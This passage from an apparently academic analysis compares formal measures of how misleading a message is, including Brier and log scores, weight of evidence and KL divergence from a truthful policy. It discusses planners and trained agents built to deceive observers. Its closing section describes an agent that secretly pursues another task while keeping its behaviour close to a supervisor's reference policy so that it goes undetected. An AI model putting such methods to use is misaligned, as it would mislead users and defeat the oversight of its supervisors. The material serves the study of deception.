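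−ln P(s*) − Σ ln [1 − P(s)],

where s runs over the false states. In the original detective case this still improves, from 3.07 to 2.77. Lewis and Fallis therefore use a more extreme case, in which the detective moves from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), and the sum worsens from 3.80 to 3.89. The summed spherical rule already goes wrong in the original case, worsening from 1.24 to 1.37.

They prove that the problem affects every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over propositions and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Under a strictly proper score, someone who gives a proposition a probability of 1/2 must expect to do better by reporting 1/2 than by reporting 0 or 1. Two half-beliefs in falsehoods therefore receive a smaller total penalty than one full belief in a falsehood. When the first state is true, moving from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) worsens the score. Because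 the score is continuous, a similar move also worsens it when the true state starts with a tiny probability and gains slightly.

Philosophers add up over propositions largely because they want to prove, from accuracy alone, that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. A planner's model of a Bayesian observer already assumes that the observer's beliefs obey these laws, so its designer can avoid these cases by using ordinary log loss. However, log loss ignores differences among the false states.

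### How near a false belief is to the truth

Suppose a meeting is at 3:00. Someone who is sure it is at 3:05 will be a little late, and someone who is sure it is at 9:00 will miss it. If each possible time is a separate state, both people have the same false mass (1), Brier score (2) and log loss (infinite).

How close a false answer is to the true one matters for some questions but not others. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven considers two people who give A, B and C probabilities of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If these are candidates in an election and C wins, there is no reason to prefer either forecast. If they are exam grades and the student gets a C, the first forecast seems better because B is closer to C than A is, but both forecasts have the same log loss and Brier score.

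Douven proves that the obvious remedy, multiplying each state's squared error by a weight that grows with the state's distance from the truth, always produces an improper rule. With one natural choice of weights, the first forecaster would expect a better score from announcing (0.146, 0.548, 0.306) than from announcing their actual probabilities. If they adopted those probabilities, they would then expect a better score from another set, and repeating this process ends with a probability of 0.833 on B.

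A more promising approach is to choose propositions that reflect distance. For each five-minute mark on the clock, the question could be whether the meeting is at that time or later. If the meeting is at 3:00, someone who is sure of 3:05 gets one of these questions wrong, and someone who is sure of 9:00 gets 72 wrong. The total probability placed on the wrong answers is the belief's average distance from the truth, in five-minute steps. Schoenfield uses similar "at least" propositions for numbers of planets.

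False mass still gives the wrong incentive to a speaker who is unsure. Suppose an assistant knows that a meeting is at either 3:00 or 9:00, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Sharing that belief has an expected false mass of 12.96. Making the listener 90% sure of 3:00 and 10% sure of 3:05 has an expected false mass of only 7.28, although the assistant knows that the meeting is not at 3:05. Schoenfield describes the same problem using planets as the example. Squaring the probability of each wrong answer before adding solves this problem, because the honest belief then has a lower expected score (6.48) than the misleading one (7.19).

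This squared version is an example of the weighted scores that Dunn recommends. Their general form is

Σ λ(X) s(v(X), P(X)),

where v(X) is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, s is a strictly proper score for a single proposition, and the weights λ(X) do not depend on which state is true. For the house, a Brier score on just the garage, roof and cellar worsens from 0.71 to 1.87 when the seller mentions the garage. If the cellar had in fact been damp, the same statement would have improved the score from 1.33 to 0.94, because it would have led the buyer to a truth about the cellar. The Brier score over the eight exclusive states worsens from 1.67 to 1.87 either way.

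Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that weighting also resolves some of the historical cases. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevented childbed fever, which counted against the theory that bad air caused it. He was right that hands carried the disease, but he wrongly blamed particles from corpses rather than microbes. If the score counts only whether hands carry the disease and whether microbes cause it, his evidence improves a typical scientist's Brier score from 3.26 to 1.96. If it instead counts the four mutually exclusive combinations of answers to those two questions, the score worsens from 1.67 to 1.96.

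The same method fails for Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light in water. The experiment ruled out Newton's particle theory in favour of Huygens's wave theory, and the weighted score worsens from 1.31 to 1.90, even though neither theory is obviously closer to the modern theory of photons. In the Michelson–Morley case, even choosing the propositions is hard, because the question of whether the earth drags the ether does not arise if there is no ether.

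Oddie argues that no proper score can fully capture nearness to the truth. He relies on Proximity, the principle that if someone spreads all their probability over a set of states and then moves it all to the one nearest the truth, their belief cannot become less accurate. The Brier score over all fifteen weather propositions violates this principle. If tomorrow will be hot and rainy, an even spread over the three false kinds of weather scores 0.35, while certainty that it will be hot and dry scores a worse 0.53.

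Changing the weights does not help. Suppose one person is certain that the weather is "hot and dry", while another divides their belief equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". On whether it will be hot and whether it will rain, the first person makes one full error and the second makes two half errors, which add up to a smaller penalty under a proper score. The second person also does better on the four exact descriptions of the weather and their denials. The two tie only on whether heat and rain go together, so Proximity can hold only if that question has all the weight.

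Suppose someone divides their belief equally between hot, dry weather and cold, dry weather. They make only half an error on the one question that counts, whether heat and rain "go together", because in cold, dry weather both are absent. Someone certain of hot, dry weather makes a full error. Yet hot and dry is closer to the truth than cold and dry, so Proximity fails here too. This argument assumes that the weights treat heat and rain alike and do not depend on the actual weather. Oddie gives a further proof for weights that do depend on it, using a slightly stronger principle.

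Dunn rejects Proximity because becoming certain of one falsehood, even one relatively close to the truth, can be a worse mistake than hedging among several. Schoenfield similarly objects that someone who cares about nearness can also care about things other than nearness and the true state's probability. She proposes a weaker principle, which applies when two beliefs differ only by swapping the probabilities of two false states, and the farther state is wrong about everything the nearer one is wrong about, and more. The belief that gives the nearer state the larger probability must then be more accurate. She shows that proper scores can satisfy this principle, and *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* extends her result to every space of states. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified approach to accuracy and nearness against Oddie.

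Schoenfield's principle does not guarantee that a nearer belief scores better. Suppose a meeting is at 3:00, and two people both give probability 0.91 to 2:50 and 0.03 to 3:05. The first person gives 0.05 to 2:55 and 0.01 to 3:10, while the second gives 0.01 to 2:55 and 0.05 to 3:10. The first person's belief is nearer the true time on average, but it has the worse squared score, 1.75 against 1.68, because the first person puts more probability on times that are too early. Plain false mass ranks the two beliefs correctly, but it also rewards the assistant for suggesting 3:05.

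## Shifts in the log-odds against the truth

Lewis and Fallis call Harry's alibi neutral between Tom and Dick because the ratio of the two suspects' probabilities stays at one to three. The log-odds shift uses the same kind of ratio to compare the true state with one false rival. By this measure, a message is misleading if it makes the rival more probable relative to the true state.

The measure comes straight from Bayes' rule. Dividing the posterior of a rival r by that of the true state s* cancels P(m), the overall probability of the message, and taking logarithms gives

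ln [P(r | m) / P(s* | m)] − ln [P(r) / P(s*)] = ln [π(m | r) / π(m | s*)].

The left side is the shift against the truth, so a positive number means the message misleads. The right side depends only on how likely the observer thinks the message is in each of the two states. For the misleading gesture over the cups, these probabilities are 7/9 for cup 1 and 2/9 for cup 2, so the gesture shifts the log-odds against the truth by ln 3.5, or 1.253 nats.

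The statistician I. J. Good called the right side the weight of evidence. Good (1979) points out in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that the philosopher Charles Peirce had used the same name in 1878. Alan Turing, who did not know of Peirce's work, added up such weights to break German naval codes. He measured them in decibans, each about 0.23 nats, and on this scale the gesture has a weight of 5.4 decibans. Good thought a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive.

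Good also shows how weight of evidence relates to log loss. The shift in log-odds equals the rise in log loss plus the rise in the logarithm of the rival's probability. For the gesture, 0.405 nats come from the fall in cup 2's probability and 0.847 from the rise in cup 1's. Log loss leaves out this second part. The gesture that leads to (2/3, 1/3, 0) shifts the log-odds 0.693 nats toward cup 1, but log loss does not change because the whole shift comes from the rise in cup 1's probability.

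### Adding up messages

Shifts over successive messages add up, provided that each ratio takes account of the messages before it. For two messages, the total is

ln [π(m₁ | r) / π(m₁ | s*)] + ln [π(m₂ | r, m₁) / π(m₂ | s*, m₁)].

*Weight of Evidence* (Good, 1985) gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six shifts the log-odds toward "loaded" by 0.693 nats, and every other result shifts them toward "fair" by 0.223. Suppose the die is fair and twelve rolls produce two sixes. Someone who truthfully reports every roll shifts the log-odds toward the truth by 0.845 nats. Someone who truthfully reports only the sixes, to a listener who thinks there were no other rolls, shifts them against the truth by 1.386. If the listener began at even odds, the probability of "fair" ends at 0.70 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

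A full and honest report can also favour the falsehood by chance. Turing proved that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative, but individual results vary widely. Good considers evidence whose weight follows a normal distribution and which favours the truth by a geometric mean of 40 to 1. Such evidence still has a 1 in 740 chance of favouring the falsehood by more than 100 to 1. A large shift against the truth may therefore reflect bad luck rather than anything the speaker chose to do.

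The conditioning matters most when messages repeat each other. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good 2003) gives a second use of the same evidence a weight of zero, because anyone who already has the evidence fully expects it. If the performer repeats the gesture, the observer should stay at 2/9 for cup 2. An observer who mistakes the repeat for new evidence will drop to 4/53, or about 0.08. A planner has to forecast which will happen. Any limit on shifts has to cover the running total, because a planner could otherwise split a large shift into small ones.

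### The same push from different priors

Suppose two observers consider a true claim, and each receives a message that they think is nine times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. One observer's probability for the claim falls from 50% to 10%, and the other's falls from 1% to about 0.11%.

| | From 50% to 10% | From 1% to 0.11% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost by the truth | 0.400 | 0.009 |
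| Rise in log loss | 1.609 | 2.188 |
| Log-odds shift against the truth | 2.197 | 2.197 |

Good argues that the weight of evidence in a trial should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent. The prior affects the verdict but not the strength of the evidence. He objects to measuring that strength by the change in probability, because a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 would then count the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1, which ends in certainty.

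Heckerman (2013), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, shows that any measure of a belief update that meets certain general requirements is an increasing or decreasing function of the likelihood ratio. The update and the prior together must determine the posterior, and successive updates must combine consistently. An update must also stay the same if the observer has already seen other evidence that is independent of it, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The change in log loss fails this last requirement. If the first observer above receives a second, independent message of the same strength, their probability for the truth falls from 10% to 1.2%. The second message raises log loss by 2.104 nats, compared with 1.609 for the first, while the log-odds shift is 2.197 for both.

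These arguments are about the strength of evidence, and it does not follow that equally strong pushes do equal damage to a belief. The second observer had almost ruled out the truth, and losing another 0.9 percentage points will seldom change what they do. The case for counting the two pushes equally is that they are equally hard to undo. Either observer would need evidence nine times as likely under the truth as under the falsehood to return to their starting belief. To reach even odds, the second observer needed evidence favoring the truth by 99 to 1 before the push and needs 891 to 1 after it.

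### Which rival?

With three or more states, the result can depend on which rival the true state is compared with. Suppose state 1 is true and belief moves from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The true state has gained probability, so log loss falls. But state 2 has gained more, so the odds of state 1 against state 2 have fallen from 1:1 to 9:10, while its odds against state 3 have risen from 1:1 to 9:1.

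Good regards weights of evidence mainly as a way to tell pairs of hypotheses apart. For larger sets, he suggests comparing every pair. To get a single score, one can take the shift against the worst rival, average the shifts over all rivals, or pool the rivals into one hypothesis.

| Change in belief | Worst rival | Average over rivals | Rivals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not cup 3" | 0 | −∞ | −0.693 |
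| Misleading gesture | 1.253 | −∞ | 0.560 |
| Move to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.105 | −1.046 | −0.492 |

Averaging the shifts across rivals works badly because the gesture rules out cup 3, which counts as an infinite gain for the truth and hides its loss to cup 1. A speaker could also make a plausible falsehood more credible and offset that in the average by refuting an absurd one. One could instead count a message as misleading only if the truth gains on no rival and loses to at least one, which is in effect how Sobel compares the beliefs that two messages induce. By that test, the gesture does not mislead compared with silence, because the truth gains on cup 3.

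Scoring the worst rival counts the gesture as misleading. It also counts every message that raises log loss as misleading, because a message that is less likely in the true state than on average across states must be more likely than average in some false state. Unlike Skyrms's second clause, it does not count "not cup 3" as misleading.

However, the worst-rival scores of separate messages cannot be added to give their combined score. Suppose a second message favors state 3 as the first favored state 2, with likelihoods in the ratio 0.45 to 0.05 to 0.50. Each message scores 0.105 against the truth, yet together they raise the truth's probability from 1/3 to 0.80. The worst rival can also be too improbable to matter much. A remark that raises the probability of a far-fetched state from one in a billion to one in a million scores 6.9 nats, even if the observer remains almost as sure of the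 truth as before.

Pooling treats "not the true state" as a single rival, so the score always has the same sign as the change in log loss, but it also makes the shift depend on the prior. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's book *Probability Theory*, the probability of evidence under the pooled rival is the average of its probabilities under the separate rivals, weighted by their priors. If the observer at the cups starts from (1/10, 3/10, 6/10), the gesture moves the pooled log-odds toward the truth by 0.693 nats. If the observer starts from an even prior, it moves them away from the truth by 0.560 nats. Against cup 1 alone, the shift is 1.253 nats away from the truth under both priors.

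Pooling also makes it harder to add up messages. Two thermometer readings may have independent errors given the temperature. But given only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a high first reading makes a high second reading more likely. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, uses a similar example to explain a theorem about three or more exclusive hypotheses. If pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, and also given that each hypothesis is false, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any particular hypothesis. A planner should therefore add up independent messages for each pair of states, and pool the rivals afterwards.

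### Near certainty

If there are only two states, raising the false one from 0.90 to 0.999 adds 0.099 to false mass and 4.7 nats to the log-odds. Raising it from 0.500 to 0.599 adds the same false mass but only 0.4 nats. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that the probability scale compresses large differences near 0 and 1, while the log-odds scale does not. Those differences matter to someone who later tries to correct the mistake. Bringing a person who is 90% sure of a falsehood back to even odds takes evidence of 9 to 1, but a person who is 99.9% sure needs evidence of 999 to 1.

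Log loss rises by almost as much in the first case, 4.6 nats. The two measures differ much more when the observer is nearly certain of the truth. Suppose a listener has the right phone number and is 99.9999% sure of it, but their confidence falls to 99.9% when a friend honestly admits to possibly misremembering a digit. Log loss rises by only 0.001 nats, but the log-odds shift against the truth is 6.9. This is about three times the shift from a lie that takes someone from 50% to 10%, so a rule based on log-odds alone would discourage honest caveats.

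Forecasts near certainty also depend heavily on possibilities that the observer model leaves out. Jaynes imagines testing a batch of widgets in which either a third or a sixth are defective, with initial odds of 10 to 1 against the worse case. Each defective widget doubles the odds that a third are defective. Fifty in a row would raise those odds to about 10¹⁴ to 1, which is hard to believe, since even then most of the batch should be good. Jaynes then adds another possibility, with a prior of one in a million, that 99% of the widgets are defective. The odds that a third are defective now peak at about 10 to 1 after seven defective widgets, then fall. Similarly, a listener who hears only evidence for one side may start to doubt the speaker, and a planner whose model omits that doubt will predict enormous shifts that don't happen.

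### Uses in planning and learning

Goal recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from its actions, already compares hypotheses in pairs. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) defines the weight of an observation for one hypothesis over another as the posterior log-odds minus the prior log-odds. In Ornik and Topcu's robbery example, this weight could measure how strongly each turn suggests one bank over another. A planner built to mislead the police would search for turns that suggest a bank other than the real target.

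In *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu 2020), the deceiver tampers with what an agent observes. In one test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens normally hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. Zhang and Zhu divide the agent's probability for the true state after a correct observation by its probability after a false one. This ratio ranges from 1 to 32.1, depending on the prior. The corresponding ratio of odds is 32.1 for every prior, a log-odds difference of 3.47 nats.

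The agent continued to treat the sounds it heard as 85% reliable after the tampering began. It chose the safe door in 895 of 1,000 trials when the sounds were genuine, 623 when they were correct only 60% of the time, and none when they were always wrong. Random sounds reduced the figure to 488 and made the agent listen 5.2 times on average instead of 1.3. Yet the expected log-odds shift from a random sound is zero, because it is as likely to push the agent toward the truth as away from it. The measure shows the harm only when a random sound is compared with a genuine one, which moves the log-odds toward the truth by 1.21 nats on average.

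Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, reward agents directly for misleading others. In the main version of their game, four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and shoot the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue players cannot see anyone else's team. For an action a, the red player receives a bonus of −ln ρ for each player it might mislead, where

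ρ = π(a | true role) / Σ π(a | z) P(z).

The sum is over the roles z, and P(z) is red's estimate of the probability the other player assigns to role z. The action probabilities also depend on what red thinks the other player believes red has seen. For instance, shooting toward the general reveals red's role only if the other player realises that red knows where the general is.

Aitchison and colleagues call ρ a Bayes factor, a term that normally means a ratio of odds. But ρ is the posterior probability of the true role divided by its prior probability, so the bonus is a rise in log loss rather than a log-odds shift. This affects which players the agent has a reason to deceive. Suppose another player is 99% sure that an agent is red, and the agent does something that is nine times as likely from a player of any other team. The other player's confidence falls to 91.7%, and the bonus is only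 0.08 nats, whereas a bonus based on log-odds would be 2.20 nats. The researchers consider it an advantage that their agents gain little from deceiving players who already know their role.

They trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. At the end, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when it had not. The researchers say that guessing from only the number of players in each role would give 0.659, and conclude that deception left blue worse off than having no observations. The data don't establish this, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is plus or minus 0.08, which includes 0.659.

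The bonus had a smaller effect on red's results. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where red loses 10 points for a rescue and gains 10 for killing the general. Red players without the bonus did not learn to hide their role, but the green player became more deceptive over time without any bonus, perhaps because red was pretending to be green and blue had started to treat green players as enemies.

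## Divergence from the belief a truthful policy would have produced

In the tiger problem, random sounds did not shift the log-odds either way on average. The harm appeared only in comparison with the genuine sounds the agent would otherwise have heard. The fourth measure makes this kind of comparison by taking the KL divergence between the observer's belief and the belief that a specified truthful policy would have produced.

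Let t be the truthful-policy posterior and q the belief that the agent in fact induced. The divergence can run in either direction:

D(t‖q) = Σ t(s) [ln t(s) − ln q(s)]

D(q‖t) = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln t(s)].

Both are zero if the two beliefs are the same and positive otherwise. Neither formula gives the true state a special role, which causes most of the measure's problems.

### An average over states that may not be actual

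If s is the true state, the bracket in the first formula is the observer's log loss under q minus their log loss under t. D(t‖q) is therefore the average extra log loss when the state is drawn from t, the truthful-policy posterior. The extra log loss can be negative in a particular state, but its average is never negative, because someone who holds belief t expects t to have a lower log loss than any other belief.

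Suppose the truthful policy in the cups example is to say "not cup 3", which gives the observer the belief t = (1/2, 1/2, 0). The misleading gesture produces q = (7/9, 2/9, 0). Compared with the truthful hint, the gesture raises the observer's log loss by ln(9/4), or 0.811 nats, if the ball is under cup 2, and lowers it by ln(14/9), or 0.442 nats, if the ball is under cup 1. D(t‖q) is the expected increase in log loss under t. Because t gives cups 1 and 2 equal weight, D(t‖q) is (0.811 − 0.442)/2, or 0.185 nats.

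| What the performer does | D(t‖q) | D(q‖t) | Actual extra log loss (ball under cup 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.405 | ∞ | 0.405 |
| Says "not cup 3" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the misleading gesture | 0.185 | 0.163 | 0.811 |
| Tells the whole truth | ∞ | 0.693 | −0.693 |

The whole truth scores worse than the misleading gesture in both directions. D(t‖q) is infinite whenever the observer rules out a state that the truthful policy would have left open, as the observer does with cup 1 when given the whole truth. D(q‖t) is infinite whenever the observer still allows for a state that the truthful policy would have ruled out, as the observer does with cup 3 after silence.

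Removing the infinities does not help. If the observer keeps a 1% chance for cup 1 after hearing the whole truth, D(t‖q) falls to 1.61, which is still almost nine times the gesture's score. If they keep a one-in-a-million chance, it is 6.21, so the score now depends mainly on a doubt too small to matter in practice. The sum of absolute differences from t has the same problem, since it is 1 for the whole truth and 5/9 for the gesture.

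These measures show how far the observer's belief is from the one a truthful policy would have produced, but not whether it is closer to the truth. For example, two performers should both say "not cup 3" when the ball is under cup 1 or cup 2. Instead, one always gestures toward the ball and the other always gestures toward the other of those two cups, and the observer interprets both performers' gestures in the same way. Each performer scores 0.185 on every trick. Compared with the honest hint, the first performer's gesture lowers the observer's log loss by 0.442 nats, while the second's raises it by 0.811 nats.

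D(q‖t) averages over the observer's final belief, so it measures how much the observer expects that belief to outperform the honest one. After the gesture, the observer expects to be 0.163 nats better off than with the honest hint, but is in fact 0.811 nats worse off. After the whole truth, the observer correctly expects to be 0.693 nats better off. A high score therefore shows that the observer took the message to be informative, whether or not it was.

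### When the average is the right one

D(t‖q) measures harm correctly if the agent knows no more than the truthful message would have conveyed. Zhang and Zhu compare what they call the true belief, which follows a genuine observation, with the deceived belief that follows a false one. In their tiger problem, genuine sounds are right 85% of the time. Suppose the listener starts at even odds and a device reverses every sound. The divergence is then 1.21 nats each time. In the 85% of cases where the genuine sound is right, the reversal raises log loss by 1.73 nats, and in the 15% where it is wrong, the reversal lowers log loss by the same amount. The average increase is 1.21 nats, which equals the divergence because the device has no information about which sounds are wrong.

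The same holds for a speaker who is unsure of the truth, if the truthful policy is to share everything they know and the listener has no further information. Any other belief then has a higher expected log loss by the speaker's own estimate. The measure also correctly gives zero divergence, whatever the diagnosis, for the patient who honestly describes symptoms to a cardiologist. The cardiologist's belief moves away from the patient's, but the truthful policy prescribes the same honest description.

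The measure also works at the opposite extreme, where the truthful policy is to tell the whole truth. D(t‖q) is then log loss, and any departure from t is toward falsehood because no belief is closer to the truth than certainty in it.

Many practical cases come close to this. In simulations by Abdulhai and colleagues, the listener believes any stated feature with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for falsehood. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a buyer starts at even odds on whether a house has a garage. The belief produced by a lie diverges from the belief produced by a true answer by 2.65 nats in either direction, while not mentioning the garage gives a D(t‖q) of 0.49 nats. This ranking is sensible because the truthful answer already takes the buyer most of the way to the truth. The measure goes wrong when the agent knows much more than the truthful policy would disclose, as the performer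 does when the policy requires only "not cup 3".

### Repairs

One fix is to count the divergence only if the induced belief has a higher log loss than the truthful one. The whole truth then scores zero, but silence still scores 0.405 and the gesture only 0.185, even though the gesture leaves less probability on the true cup. Silence raises the observer's log loss by 0.405 nats whether the ball is under cup 1 or cup 2. The gesture raises it by more than that if the ball is under one of these cups and lowers it if the ball is under the other. The divergence averages over both cases, so an improvement that the observer will not get reduces the gesture's score.

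This repair also loses an advantage of the divergence, its sensitivity to changes among the false states. Suppose the truthful policy is silence, and a gesture moves the observer from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 0), where the second cup is the true one. Log loss doesn't change, so a rule that counts only rises in log loss misses the gesture, although D(q‖t) is 0.462. Counting every departure that fails to lower log loss would catch this case, but it would miss the same gesture if the true cup's probability rose even slightly.

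It is simpler to keep the truthful-policy baseline and drop the divergence. The score is then the actual extra log loss,

ln t(s*) − ln q(s*),

where s* is the true state. This puts the four messages in a sensible order: 0.811 for the gesture, 0.405 for silence, 0 for "not cup 3" and −0.693 for the whole truth. It is the measure of probability lost by the true state with a different starting point, so it too ignores how the false probability is spread. One can use the Brier score instead, which gives 0.710, 0.167, 0 and −0.5, and also counts the move to (2/3, 1/3, 0) as misleading compared with silence. But this brings back the detective whose score worsens when a suspect is cleared.

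These signed scores require the true state. The divergence requires only the two beliefs, so it is convenient for someone auditing an agent without knowing the facts. But a planner that knows the true state has no reason to average over false ones.

### What should the belief be compared with?

The signed score makes it easy to compare baselines, because only the starting point changes.

| Extra log loss compared with: | The prior | "Not cup 3" | The whole truth |
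|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| Says "not cup 3" | −0.405 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Makes the misleading gesture | 0.405 | 0.811 | 1.504 |
| Tells the whole truth | −1.099 | −0.693 | 0 |

If the performer can name the cup, the last column also gives the comparison with the best available message. If the most they can say is "not cup 3", the middle column gives that comparison.

The messages rank in the same order in every column, so a planner that minimises the score in a single situation will choose the same message whichever baseline its designer picks. The baseline matters for a rule that forbids misleading messages, because it determines which messages have a positive score. With D(t‖q), the baseline also affects the order. The whole truth is the worst message when the truthful policy is "not cup 3" and the best when the policy is full disclosure.

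Sobel gives two objections to using the prior. A message can count as deceptive even when the sender's choice of message does not affect what the receiver believes, and sometimes the sender cannot avoid sending a deceptive message. Suppose an observer becomes suspicious of cup 1 as soon as the show begins, and will end up with the belief (7/9, 2/9, 0) whatever the performer says or does. Every message, including the plain truth, raises log loss by 0.405 nats compared with the prior, but scores zero compared with the best available message.

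Only an observer who departs from Bayes' rule can produce this result. For an observer who follows it, the probabilities of all the possible messages add up to 1, both in the true state and overall. Some message must therefore be at least as likely in the true state as it is overall, and that message does not raise log loss. This holds even if the observer is wrong about the performer's policy.

The performer may be unable to send that message. Suppose an observer expects the performer to call out "cup 2" half the time when the ball is there, and otherwise to stay silent. Silence then moves the observer's belief to (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), which raises log loss by 0.511 nats if the ball is under cup 2. By the standard of the prior, a performer who has lost their voice would then mislead the observer by staying silent, but by Sobel's standard they wouldn't, because they have no alternative. A truthful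 policy should likewise contain only messages the agent can send.

In practice, the two standards differ on partial disclosure. "Not cup 3" improves on the prior, so it is not deceptive if the prior is the standard, but Sobel counts it as deceptive when the performer could have named the cup. He notes that the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive practices similarly allow that leaving out information may be deceptive. Under the guidelines, a practice is judged by its effect on a consumer who acts reasonably, and that effect must be material to the consumer.

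Fallis and Lewis disagree with Sobel about partial disclosure. They hold that merely preventing someone from becoming better informed keeps them in the dark, which may be sneaky without being deceptive. This view leads them to the awkward conclusion that firefly mimicry can stop being misleading once it is established. A predatory *Photuris* female copies the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males that respond. When this mimicry began, the signal was misleading because it made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once the population reaches equilibrium, the signal raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that no female is there. The male then knows more than he did before the signal, but much less about whether the female is a predator than he would if each kind of female gave her own signal.

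McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to how a population of senders uses a signal. As Fallis and Lewis explain it, the receiver knows only the average sender's strategy and interprets signals accordingly. A particular sender misuses a signal if a receiver who knew that sender's own strategy would consider the true state more probable, and some false state less probable, than the actual receiver does. Misuse counts as deception if it benefits the sender.

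The condition about a false state is redundant when the states are exclusive, since any probability the true state gains must come from false ones. Misuse is therefore again extra log loss. The induced belief comes from the average sender's strategy, and the baseline is the belief of someone who knows this sender's own strategy. For example, suppose performers on average make the gesture at the usual rates of 7/9 for cup 1 and 2/9 for cup 2, but one performer makes it only when the ball is under cup 2. Someone who knew this would be certain of cup 2 on seeing the gesture. An ordinary observer gives cup 2 a probability of 2/9, so the extra log loss is 1.504 nats.

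Fallis and Lewis argue that misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. If every sender uses the same strategy, no one departs from the average, so there is no misuse, yet the gesture still misleads the receiver when the ball is under cup 2. To show that misuse isn't sufficient, they suppose that a signal normally moves belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and that one sender gives it only in states 1 and 2. If state 1 is true, someone who knew this sender would give that state a probability of 1/2, compared with 2/5 for everyone else, so both conditions hold. But the signal has still raised the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/5. The receiver just doesn't realize that this sender is more careful than the others.

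The gesture's rates could arise because every performer gestures toward the wrong cup 2/9 of the time, or because 2/9 of performers always do so and the rest never do. An observer who cannot tell the performers apart reaches the same belief either way. Yet nobody misuses the gesture in the uniform population, while everybody does in the mixed one. Even the honest performers there count as misusing it, because someone who knew that a performer was honest would be certain of cup 1 rather than 7/9 sure. Only the requirement that the sender benefit can separate honest performers from dishonest ones in that population.

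McWhirter, in *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, finds that the definition allows universal deception in equilibrium, contrary to Kant. Given the two conditions above, this can happen only if senders differ from one another.

### Who specifies the truthful policy?

More than one policy can satisfy a requirement to be truthful. Sobel calls a strategy honest if every message it sends is true, and completely honest if every message is the whole truth. When the ball is under cup 2, four literal statements about its location are true. Suppose a credulous observer would have heard one of these statements but sees the misleading gesture instead.

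| What the truthful policy would have said | Truthful-policy posterior | Extra log loss from the gesture | D(t‖q) for the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cup 2" | (0, 1, 0) | 1.504 | 1.504 |
| "Not cup 3" | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.811 | 0.185 |
| "Not cup 1" | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.811 | ∞ |
| "Cup 1, 2 or 3" | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.405 | ∞ |

"Not cup 3" and "not cup 1" are equally informative, and each rules out one empty cup. But the divergence for the same gesture is 0.185 if one is the truthful message and infinite if the other is. The extra log loss is the same for both policies, because it depends only on the probability the truthful policy would have put on the true cup.

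A truthful policy may also choose among true messages at random. If it sends "not cup 1" or "not cup 3" with equal probability, one can compute the divergence for each message and average the results, or average the two beliefs first and compute one divergence. For a performer who stays silent, the first method gives 0.405. The second uses the belief (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and gives 0.059. Averaging the divergences is better, since no observer would hold the averaged belief.

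The designer must also decide whether to assume the observer knows that the policy is truthful. Suppose a distrustful observer thinks a performer is twice as likely to say "not cup 3" when the ball is under cup 3 as when it is under either of the others. The honest hint would then leave this observer at (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Relative to that belief, the loss from the gesture is only 0.118 nats, compared with 0.811 if the observer trusts the hint. The lower figure reflects what this performer could have achieved by being honest on this occasion, while the higher one reflects what the observer would have gained from a performer they had reason to trust. The lower figure is the relevant one if the question is whether the performer misled this observer, but using it has the drawback of excusing agents whose bad reputation has made their honesty worthless.

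How much a truthful policy should disclose is a judgement about what the speaker owes the listener, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. Full disclosure is a natural standard for the location of a ball but a poor one for a doctor with a long file or a negotiator with a confidential reserve price. The Federal Trade Commission's conditions suggest an intermediate policy, which discloses whatever would matter to a reasonable consumer's choice. Sobel points out that this doesn't specify what kind of receiver is reasonable, since a credulous one and a fully rational one might both qualify. Whoever writes the policy has much the same power as whoever writes the list of propositions for false mass, and an agent free to write its own policy could choose a vague one.

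### Divergence between behaviours

Research on deceptive control also uses KL divergence and a reference policy, but it usually compares distributions of behaviour rather than beliefs. In the setting of Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, a supervisor gives an agent a policy to follow, and the agent secretly pursues another task. The agent looks for a policy that achieves its own task with at least some required probability while minimising

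D(paths under the agent's policy ‖ paths under the reference policy).

Here a low score means that the deception is likely to succeed, because the agent's behaviour looks like what the supervisor expects.

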